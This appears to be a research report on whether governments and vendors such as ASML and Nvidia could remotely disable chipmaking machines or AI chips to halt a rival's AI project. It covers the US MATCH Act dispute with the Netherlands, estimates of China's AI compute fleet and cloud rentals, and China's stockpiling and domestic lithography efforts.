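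Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice by late June to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Their objections became sharper in November, when the foreign ministry told Politico that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that measures reaching into another country's jurisdiction are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The Dutch parliament also sided with ASML, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026).

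On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that his government was focused on making sure the act did not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). After publicly reassuring China about chip machines, the Dutch government would find it hard to help disable them a few months later.

The dispute then spread to the European Union, whose trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised the bill with the US trade representative. He said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in playing up the quarrel, but other outlets reported the same remark. France's trade minister said the EU would respond if companies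 like ASML suffered, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise and planned to discuss it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters' *Le Premier ministre néerlandais qualifie de « extrêmement imprudentes » les mesures américaines*.

Europeans have objections besides sovereignty. Freedom Bunker cites the Center for European Policy Analysis, which argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China, and that Washington's attitude to Russia has made Europeans suspicious. The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis complains that the United States wants to block European machines while letting some American companies sell AI chips to China. The same objections would apply if the Dutch were asked to agree to disabling machines, which is far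 more hostile than restricting trade.

American pressure has sometimes worked without a new law. In 2019 ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. According to Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, the Americans shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. The newsletter concludes that Congress should leave Trump free to bargain. But that case involved one machine that hadn't left the Netherlands. More than 300 DUV machines are now thought to be running in Chinese fabs, so ASML and the Dutch would give up far more by agreeing to a shutdown.

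### The defence bill in December 2026

The act's sponsors are trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. On 13 July, Ricketts and Kim filed an amendment to the Senate's version of the bill. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) lists the amendment among more than a hundred others, and Amuse on X identifies it as the MATCH Act. The Senate left it "to lie on the table", meaning senators had not voted on it but could take it up later.

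In early December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law and its place in the defence bill was undecided. The Korea Times reported at the time that the Senate's defence bill already contained the act, but this was probably premature. Ricketts's office told The Epoch Times on 25 November that it expected the act to be in the bill, according to Zhang. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, written after Nvidia's chief executive testified on 1 December, says Congress would decide within weeks. The defence bill was still in final negotiations on 2 December, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

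If the bill passes, the administration may still have some choice about using it. According to Zhang, the Senate version requires restrictions on foreign companies only if diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially undermine American security. Officials who wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could decide that these conditions had not been met. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters that the administration could choose not to implement the law. According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration has not substantively updated American chip controls since they were last tightened in December 2024, so he may be right.

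### What the vendors would lose

ASML would lose a lot of money if it cut off China, though less than it would have in 2025. Press figures for China's share of its 2025 revenue range from 29.1 percent of net sales (Zhang) to "nearly a third" (Politico, quoted by Freedom Bunker). The higher figure may count only machines, not service. China's share fell to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and ASML expects about 20 percent for the whole year.

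Losing only its Chinese service business would cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion, by the figures usually cited, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk, according to IO+. A service ban might leave some of those sales intact. After a remote shutdown, hardly any Chinese fab would buy from ASML again unless it had no alternative.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the proposed restrictions would make China develop competing machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports his view. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers now win more than 25 percent of their home market, up from less than 10 percent in 2021, according to Hindustan Times. Controls tightened over the same period, although that doesn't prove they caused the rise. Revenue from China also helps pay for the research that keeps foreign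 toolmakers ahead.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, thinks ASML will lose the Chinese market even without a ban. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out. If he is right, a ban would cost ASML only the sales it could have made before then. ASML's managers still have reason to want that revenue, and nobody knows how many years it would last.

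ASML would also face the cost of breaking contracts. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be unable to obey both China and the country imposing the sanctions. A customer whose machines ASML had deliberately stopped could claim for lost production as well as the missing service. A mistaken shutdown would be expensive even in a friendly country. If ASML halted TSMC's fabs over an invasion that never came, TSMC would want compensation, and ASML would want a government to promise in advance to cover the claim.

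Other customers would also learn that ASML can stop a machine and is willing to do it. They couldn't take their EUV orders elsewhere, so they would more likely demand tighter limits on ASML's remote access, or disconnect their machines whenever they feared a dispute. Buyers of DUV machines could go to the Japanese company Nikon instead. Nvidia, by contrast, would lose little business with Chinese data centres, because it sells almost nothing to them now. Its risk is in Europe, the Gulf and Asia, where buyers would wonder whether their own chips might be shut down next.

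### A wartime plan and a peacetime request

Governments could agree on a shutdown before a crisis or wait to negotiate until they wanted one. The table compares a plan to stop EUV machines in Taiwan during an invasion with a peacetime request to stop DUV machines in China. Its times are rough judgements, since no government has published a plan for either.

| Stage | Invasion plan agreed in advance | Peacetime request |
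|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | Months or years, but finished before the crisis | Months or years, starting with the request |
| Legal order | Drafted and waiting for a signature | A disputed power or a new law, then possibly a court case |
| The command itself | Built and tested with TSMC's help | Built without the owner's help |
| Trigger | An agreed sign, such as troops landing | Contested intelligence about a rival's AI work |
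| From trigger to command | Minutes to hours | Weeks at best, more likely months |
| Warning to the owner | Not relevant, because TSMC is part of the plan | Long, if the debate is public |

Before anyone could send a shutdown command under the invasion plan, the Dutch government, ASML, TSMC and Taiwan would have to agree on who gives the order and on what evidence. The United States would want to be involved too. Each decision-maker would need a deputy in case they were asleep or out of contact, and TSMC would have to authorise the command beforehand. ASML would also need a promise of compensation for a false alarm.

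The Dutch government reportedly discussed the threat with ASML and ran simulations, but no finished plan is publicly known. The time available could be short, since the Chinese analyst whom McKinney and Harris cited said that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours. If a shutdown still required a Dutch cabinet meeting and a call to Washington, half of that time might pass before ASML received an order.

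Every extra approval adds a chance of delay. Suppose five parties must all approve a shutdown, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so within an hour. The chance that all five approve in time is 33 percent. If four of them agree in advance and leave the decision to the fifth, the chance rises to 80 percent, but the four must then trust the fifth not to shut down TSMC's fabs by mistake.

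A peacetime request would need the same agreements without an invasion to justify them. The United States would have to persuade the Dutch government that a Chinese AI project was dangerous enough to justify disabling machines that ASML had sold legally. Dutch ministers would have to find a legal basis and answer to their parliament, and they could expect retaliation from Beijing. ASML could challenge the order in court, and its engineers would still need a connection to the machines, which the fabs' operators can refuse.

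Chinese fabs would hear about a public dispute of this kind long before ASML sent a command, just as they have been able to follow the debate over the MATCH Act since April 2026. The governments could try to keep the request secret by telling only a few ministers, intelligence officers and ASML staff. This might cut the delay to weeks, but it would be a covert operation against a customer's property that neither parliament nor the courts could check beforehand.

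Stopping supplies from American companies, as in 2022 and 2025, remains the quickest option in peacetime because Washington needs nobody else's consent. Officials apparently used "is informed" letters for design software in 2025. The House committee's version of the MATCH Act would have them send such letters to foreign toolmakers too, describing what the companies may no longer do, but only after the allies' deadline had passed.

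## How much computing power would a rival lose, and when?

If governments and a vendor agreed to act, the size of the loss would depend on what they could switch off. If they stopped chipmaking machines, China would lose no computing power on the first day and perhaps a quarter of it after a year. Vendors could use licences to stop imported chips within a month, but no AI chip in China has such a licence. Closing cloud accounts would take effect immediately, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent.

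### What a decisive halt would require

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For this kind of decisive halt, the saboteur has to disable a particular project before it succeeds, and can strike again if the project recovers. They recommend chip controls mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

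The older idea of a pivotal act is more demanding. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term for an action, probably carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he uses to illustrate how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan. Such an act would have to reach every country, including the one that carried it out, and its effect would have to last.

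To stop a single project, a halt has to take effect before the training run ends, which could mean within weeks. It also has to reach nearly all of the rival's chips, because a small part of a large fleet is still a lot of computing power.

Analysts measure fleets of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak, a reasonable assumption for training, does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Suppose a rival has three million H100-equivalents, roughly what China probably has, and a halt misses 5 percent of them. The 150,000 still running could do 1.5 × 10^26 operations in thirty days. American developers once had to report a model to their government if training it took more than 10^26 operations. To keep the rival below that threshold for a month, the halt would have to stop about 97 percent of its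 chips.

Stopping 3 percent of the chips might be enough for a few days if those chips were running the crucial project. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the owner could resume the work on other chips.

How long the halt has to last depends on its purpose. A three-month halt gives the rival's opponent about three months to negotiate or finish its own work. If the rival then gets its chips back, it can resume from its last saved copy.

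### How many AI chips does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, so the Chinese share comes to a little over one million. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

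Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legal channels with evidence from the grey market inside China. Its largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has escaped notice. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The ends of the range imply totals of 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

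A Chinese count gives a similar figure for the part that excludes smuggled chips. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, and that the research firm IDC projected 1,037 by the end of the year. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so IDC's figure equals about 1.05 million H100s at the same numerical precision.

Nvidia had supplied at least 0.9 million of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China's fleet at the end of 2025, or about half. This counts the smuggled chips and the H20s that China imported legally (about 220,000 H100-equivalents), but not the older Nvidia chips it bought before the controls tightened.

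That share has probably fallen since. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and assumes Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic production. All Chinese makers together would then add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, bringing the fleet to three million at the end of 2026. Nvidia's share would be about 30 percent, or 40 percent if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate.

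The three million figure may still be too low. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States (*Geopolitics of AI*). The 10 percent is about twice the earlier figure for Chinese ownership, perhaps because customs records include some of the smuggling.

These totals compare peak speeds, which overstate how useful Huawei's chips are in practice. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Losing the Nvidia chips would therefore hurt Chinese training more than their share of the totals suggests.

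China may also have a lot of spare capacity. A second estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, works backwards from how much AI work the country does and assumes that about 20 percent of its installed chips are running at any moment. That assumption is contested, and changing it by one percentage point changes the estimated total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents. If the 20 percent figure is roughly right, China could offset the loss of many chips by using the rest more, unless the idle chips are broken or hard to use.

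A government could also move chips from other work to its most important project. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. If the same is true in China, its government would have plenty of chips to move.

### What Huawei can make and what it has in store

Most of Huawei's recent chips used foreign parts. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute's report on DUV machines, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through a shell company in 2024, and most of the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips it shipped in 2025 used processors from such wafers. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect.

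Those stocks are nearly gone. In Epoch's model, the memory runs out in 2026, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that Huawei is running out of TSMC's dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch expects for 2026, only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 430,000 use old stock or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

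Huawei also has unfinished chips in its factories. Epoch assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the Ascend that contains it. The unfinished chips could add at most five months of supply after the machines stopped, because any wafer still waiting for an exposure could not be finished.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million dies, which they think China's DUV machines can almost certainly print. Recent Ascend chips use two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's estimate. Leftover TSMC dies could explain part of the difference, or Huawei may have raised its target.

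Making either number of chips would take surprisingly few lithography machines. A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size used in Huawei's newest Ascend chips. If only 20 percent of the dies work, a wafer yields enough for 14 chips at two dies each, so 1.5 million chips take about 105,000 wafers. Each wafer goes through about 80 lithography steps, and if a dozen of them are done four times, it needs up to 116 exposures. That comes to about 12 million exposures a year. Fedasiuk and Torres put one machine's theoretical limit at 2.4 million a year, so five machines would be enough at that speed, or ten at half speed.

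A real fab would need more machines, because they break down and fabs reserve some for particular layers. Memory also needs its own machines. But a remote stop that missed 5 percent of China's estimated 343 immersion machines would leave 17 running. If those were in the right fab, they might be enough to print all of Huawei's processors.

Memory makers may be a better target, because high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Most of the Chinese supply comes from one company, CXMT, which would devote about 9 percent of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If CXMT lost some of its machines, it could partly compensate by using a larger share of the working ones for this memory.

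### Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents abroad, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The upper figure is the most that could be available to them after American laboratories take their share, and the real amount is probably far lower. Even the lower figure would add more than a fifth to China's own fleet. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and apparently don't report it to the US government either.

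The United States began to restrict these rentals on 19 November 2026, when a rule from BIS (2026), the American export-control bureau, took effect. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

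The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips would be useful for running finished models but not for training a very large one.

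Under the rule, a data centre that was already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials will consider each application separately, so some rentals may continue. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, can be exempt.

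The stated threat to a foreign operator that ignores the rule is the loss of future chips. Its current chips would keep running, and its Chinese customers' accounts would stay active.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The journalist Andrew Moran reports that Nvidia says it will apply the new rule and support such a law.

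In an emergency, Washington could act faster by ordering American cloud companies to close Chinese companies' accounts. The American companies own about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the order would cover most of the places where a Chinese company could rent it.

### If new supply stopped

A supply stop keeps a rival's fleet of chips at its present size, so the loss depends on how fast the fleet would have grown. If the fleet would have doubled each year and supply stops at once, after a year the rival has half the computing power it would otherwise have had. If six months' worth of chips are already in production or storage, the fleet keeps growing for six months, and at the end of the year the rival has 71 percent.

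If a rival's fleet would have multiplied by g each year and the rival has p years' worth of chips in reserve, it loses nothing until the reserve runs out. After that, the share of computing power it has lost by year t, compared with what it would otherwise have had, is 1 − g^−(t − p).

Doubling is probably too fast a growth rate to assume for China, although the world's stock of AI computing power is probably growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *AI chips* reports that new capacity has been doubling every nine months. But if China starts 2027 with three million H100-equivalents and its own factories add 1.1 million again, its fleet will grow by 37 percent. Even that may be too high, because Epoch expects Huawei's output to reach only about one million a year by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

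| Growth per year without the stop | Loss after three months, no reserve | Loss after a year, no reserve | Loss after a year, six months' reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 percent (China's own output) | 8% | 27% | 14% |
| Doubling | 16% | 50% | 29% |
| Tripling (the world in 2025) | 24% | 67% | 42% |

A training project depends on the total work the fleet does over time, and freezing the fleet's growth reduces that total by less than it reduces the fleet's final size. If the fleet would otherwise have doubled over the year, the frozen fleet would still do 69 percent of the work the growing one would have done, even with no reserve. With six months' reserve, it would do 90 percent.

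A supply stop therefore hurts the fastest-growing fleet most, and that fleet is American.

### Five ways to cut China's computing power

The next table applies this to a Chinese fleet of three million H100-equivalents that would have grown by 1.1 million over the year. Each percentage is the loss compared with what China would otherwise have had at that point. Where there is a range for machines or service, the low end assumes a six-month reserve and the high end assumes no reserve.

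| Case | After one day | After three months | After a year | Has anyone shown that it can be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop of all EUV machines in Taiwan | 0% | 0–4% | 0–10% | No, only anonymous reports |
| Remote stop of all DUV machines in China | 0% | 0–8% | 14–27% | No |
| Withdrawal of service from DUV machines in China | 0% | Under 1% | 1–4% | Yes, but nobody has tried it with ASML's machines |
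| Expiry of monthly licences on all imported chips | 1% | 28% | 22% | No, the chips have no such licences |
| Closure of all rented accounts | 18% or more | 18% or more | 18% or more | Yes, but the amount rented is unknown |

Stopping Taiwan's EUV machines would hardly affect China, because China can't legally buy most of the AI chips made with them. China would lose smuggled chips. The high figures assume that smugglers would otherwise bring in 480,000 H100-equivalents over the year, which is Epoch's estimate for 2025. New controls on shipments to Malaysia and other transit countries could make that number much smaller. The shutdown would also limit how much newly built computing capacity China could rent.

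Stopping China's own DUV machines would do more, but only if the command reached almost every machine and the owners couldn't undo it. The loss also depends heavily on how fast China's fleet would have grown. If the fleet would have doubled, the loss after a year would be 29 to 50 percent.

Withdrawing service has the smallest effect of the five measures in the first year. The figures are based on the assumption that output falls steadily to half its initial level over 18 months.

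The licence case is a hypothetical in which every Nvidia chip in China, about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, already needs a monthly licence and renewal dates are spread evenly. The percentage of computing power lost falls after the last licence expires because domestic chips would make up a growing share of China's total. The loss would be zero with the chips China actually has.

Closing rented accounts is the only case in the table that could remove a large amount of computing power on the first day using existing means. The loss would be 18 percent if China rents 670,000 H100-equivalents on top of its own three million, and if both would have grown at the same rate. If it rents 9 million, the upper limit, the loss would be 75 percent. But the November rule let existing providers keep serving Chinese customers until February, so the loss on the first day was close to zero.

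A customer that lost its cloud account during a training run would lose any work stored only with the provider. If it had a recent copy elsewhere, it could continue training on Chinese chips, though more slowly and perhaps after rewriting software for Huawei's processors.

None of the five measures affects a Huawei chip already running in China. Even if all five worked perfectly and together, China would still have domestic chips equivalent to about 2.1 million H100s. In theory, those chips could do 2 × 10^27 operations in thirty days, about twenty times the 10^26 that a halt would have to prevent.

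### What the side that acts would lose

If Taiwan's EUV machines were shut down, the United States would lose far more AI computing power than China. Epoch expects Nvidia to supply 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times as many as Huawei, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. If American computing power would otherwise have tripled over the year, and Taiwan supplied all the new chips, the United States would end the year with 42 to 67 percent less than it would have had without the shutdown. China would have at most 10 percent less. TSMC's fabs in Arizona would reduce the American loss somewhat.

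The United States would still be well ahead. Epoch estimates that it has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the American fleet stopped growing and China added another 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about five times as much after a year. The gap could narrow faster if the halt continued. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

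A shutdown would be expensive from the start. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. At roughly $40,000 each, Epoch's price for Nvidia's B300, those chips are worth about $236 billion, or $650 million a day. That figure leaves out the phone and computer processors that TSMC makes on the same machines. Chips already in production would delay the shortage, but a fab that normally runs near full capacity can't easily make up the lost output later.

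The shutdown would add little to these losses if China was about to capture the fabs anyway. But if the alarm was false, the shutdown would cause all of them until ASML's engineers got the machines printing accurately again.

Stopping the DUV machines in China would not hurt TSMC, but it would hurt foreign manufacturers that buy ordinary Chinese chips for cars and appliances, because the same kinds of machines print those chips. Closing rented accounts would cost much less. The cloud companies would lose their Chinese customers' fees but keep the chips, which they could rent to others because demand exceeds supply.

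Outside AI, China would be more vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Epoch traced chips through the two economies, modelled both a shock to Taiwan's output and a wider break in trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed. So losing Taiwan's fabs could do more damage to Chinese industry as a whole while taking more AI computing power from the United States.

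## How would a rival prepare for a shutdown, and answer one?

A rival that expected to lose foreign machines or chips could limit the damage beforehand. China has stockpiled lithography machines, started building its own, and kept Nvidia's chips out of some data centres. It did most of this because of export controls and an older policy of self-sufficiency. Only the measures against Nvidia are clearly linked to fear of a remote shutdown.

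### Buying machines before a ban

Chinese chipmakers tend to buy ahead when they expect a new restriction. Shen (2023) reported that China imported $2.58 billion of lithography machines in the first seven months of 2023, more than ASML had forecast selling there in the whole year. New Dutch export rules took effect that September. The economist Sander Tordoir said Beijing was buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" (quoted in Centre for European Reform, *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*).

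Chinese fabs kept buying for two more years. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that they bought about 90 machines of one immersion model in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, those purchases would be about 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in those years. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also says that most of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024.

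Some of these machines went into storage. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, ASML's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, which suggests that many machines had not yet been installed. In the Korea JoongAng Daily's *After stock market whiplash, Korea's chip industry now faces growing China risk*, the Korean chip analyst Lee Joo-wan attributes Chinese memory makers' rapid gains in market share to stockpiled equipment, which he thinks has been coming into use since 2025. CXMT's share of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose from about 3 to 8 percent in a year.

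A stockpile protects a chipmaker against a ban on sales, but it does much less against a remote shutdown by the vendor. A machine still in its crate can't be stopped remotely and can supply spare parts. Once installed, it runs ASML's software and wears out like any other, so a chipmaker that buys more of them depends more on ASML. If Chinese chipmakers had mainly feared a remote shutdown, they probably would not have spent billions on ASML's machines after Bloomberg's story of May 2024. They may have had no better choice, or may have decided that they could always unplug the machines.

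### Keeping Nvidia's chips out

In 2025, the year of the H20 dispute, Chinese officials discouraged the country's technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security. That November, two anonymous sources told Reuters that stricter guidance required new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Under the guidance, projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

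The sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationwide. It could affect many projects, because most Chinese data centres have received some state support. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021.

The 30 percent limit suggests that fear of a shutdown was not the only motive. If Beijing had thought Nvidia could disable its chips at any moment, the working data centres would have been the urgent problem, but the order was strictest on unfinished ones. Beijing may have wanted to win future orders for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, or it may have feared a shutdown but still needed the computing power it already had.

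Avoiding Nvidia chips reduces a rival's computing power even if nobody ever shuts one down. Suppose a data centre can afford either Nvidia chips that provide 100 units of computing power or Chinese chips that provide 60. On average, the Chinese chips provide more computing power only if the Nvidia chips have more than a 40 percent chance of being disabled as soon as they are installed. A government might still choose the Chinese chips even if the chance were much lower, because a shutdown would probably come in a crisis, when it needed the chips most.

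### The first Chinese DUV machines

New Chinese fabs usually have to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that this rule is unwritten and that officials reject most applications below the threshold, but make exceptions for advanced production lines where no Chinese alternative exists. Lithography is the largest gap in what Chinese suppliers can provide.

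On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. It cited two anonymous people and said the company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

Reuters then confirmed through its own source that production had begun and named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. But the Reuters story, which The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, credits the production numbers to The Information. So the widely repeated "five and 20" seems to come from the same two people.

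The Russian article *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026) says Aishengna announced these figures itself. That is probably a mistake, since Reuters found that the company had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations. The article also cites a higher Financial Times figure of up to 12 machines, which a company called Yuliangsheng hopes to build by the end of 2026. According to Reuters, Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and has absorbed its engineers. The two figures may therefore describe the same machines, so adding them could count some machines twice.

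The machines cannot yet replace ASML's. Reuters' source expected more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote that a handful of machines is "not the same" as machines fit for mass production, which have to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. DonanımHaber's *Çin'den ASML'ye meydan okuma*, a Turkish summary of The Information's report, says that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts China's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

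China is thought to have bought 343 machines from ASML. If China's own production stayed at 20 machines a year after 2027, it would take until late 2043 to build that many. If production doubled every year instead, it would take until early 2031.

An AI project would need far fewer machines. About five running at ASML's theoretical top speed could print all of Huawei's AI processors for 2026. It would take 20 Chinese machines running at a quarter of that speed, or about one year's planned production. This assumes the Chinese machines are accurate enough for multipatterning, which nobody has shown.

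### The EUV prototype

China has also built a partly working EUV machine. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by that December. Two people with knowledge of the project said the government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

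The team's main technical obstacle is obtaining mirrors like those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The team has taken parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

ASML's history suggests 2030 is optimistic. It built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips followed in 2019. The same 18-year delay would put China's first commercial EUV chips in 2043. China should need less time, because it can copy a design that is known to work. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters the project was "technically feasible" and only a question of time. The Russian article cites a UBS estimate that China is about ten years behind.

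Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that engineers can learn how components work by taking machines apart, but not how to make thousands of processes work together, manage the suppliers or maintain the finished machine. This is a strong argument about smuggled machines, but it is weaker against a team of ASML veterans, who brought some of that experience with them.

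Chinese claims about lithography also have a poor record. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress to win money and recognition from Beijing. Boasting is less likely in the case of the EUV prototype, because nobody announced it. The recruits worked under false names, and the public learned of the prototype only from Reuters' sources.

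For AI computing, the prototype matters less for now than the older DUV machines China already has, because Chinese fabs can use those machines to make advanced AI chips today. The Center for a New American Security made this argument soon after the Reuters story, according to TrendForce.

### What China would have done anyway

Most of these preparations originated before the 2024 reports about remote shut-offs. CSIS traces China's goal of self-sufficiency in chips to a 2006 government plan. A more detailed roadmap from 2015 called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, so the machines of 2026 look like a late result of that roadmap. Aishengna dates from August 2023, nine months before Bloomberg's story.

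Fear of being cut off played a part in China's efforts to replace American technology. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and China's leaders treated this as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, and more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No important American control applied to YMTC then, but it expected a ban on sales and support. Nothing in CSIS's account suggests that it was worried about a remote shutdown.

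Sources disagree about how much the controls sped up China's efforts to make its own chipmaking equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* argues that every ban gives China more reason to make its own. CSIS agrees that the controls increased China's desire to do so, but says that desire alone isn't enough to produce the machines. It notes that Chinese equipment makers were already increasing their research spending rapidly before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar cells without such controls.

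| Preparation | When it began | Probable main cause | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling DUV machines | By 2023 | Expected export bans | A sales ban and, through spare parts, service withdrawal |
| Keeping Nvidia's chips out of state-funded data centres | 2025 | Support for Chinese chipmakers and fear of a shutdown | Any switch on future Nvidia chips |
| Chinese DUV machines | Target set in 2015 | Self-sufficiency policy, reinforced by export controls | Any switch ASML holds, once the machines work well |
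| EUV prototype | About 2019 | The ban on buying EUV machines | Nothing yet |

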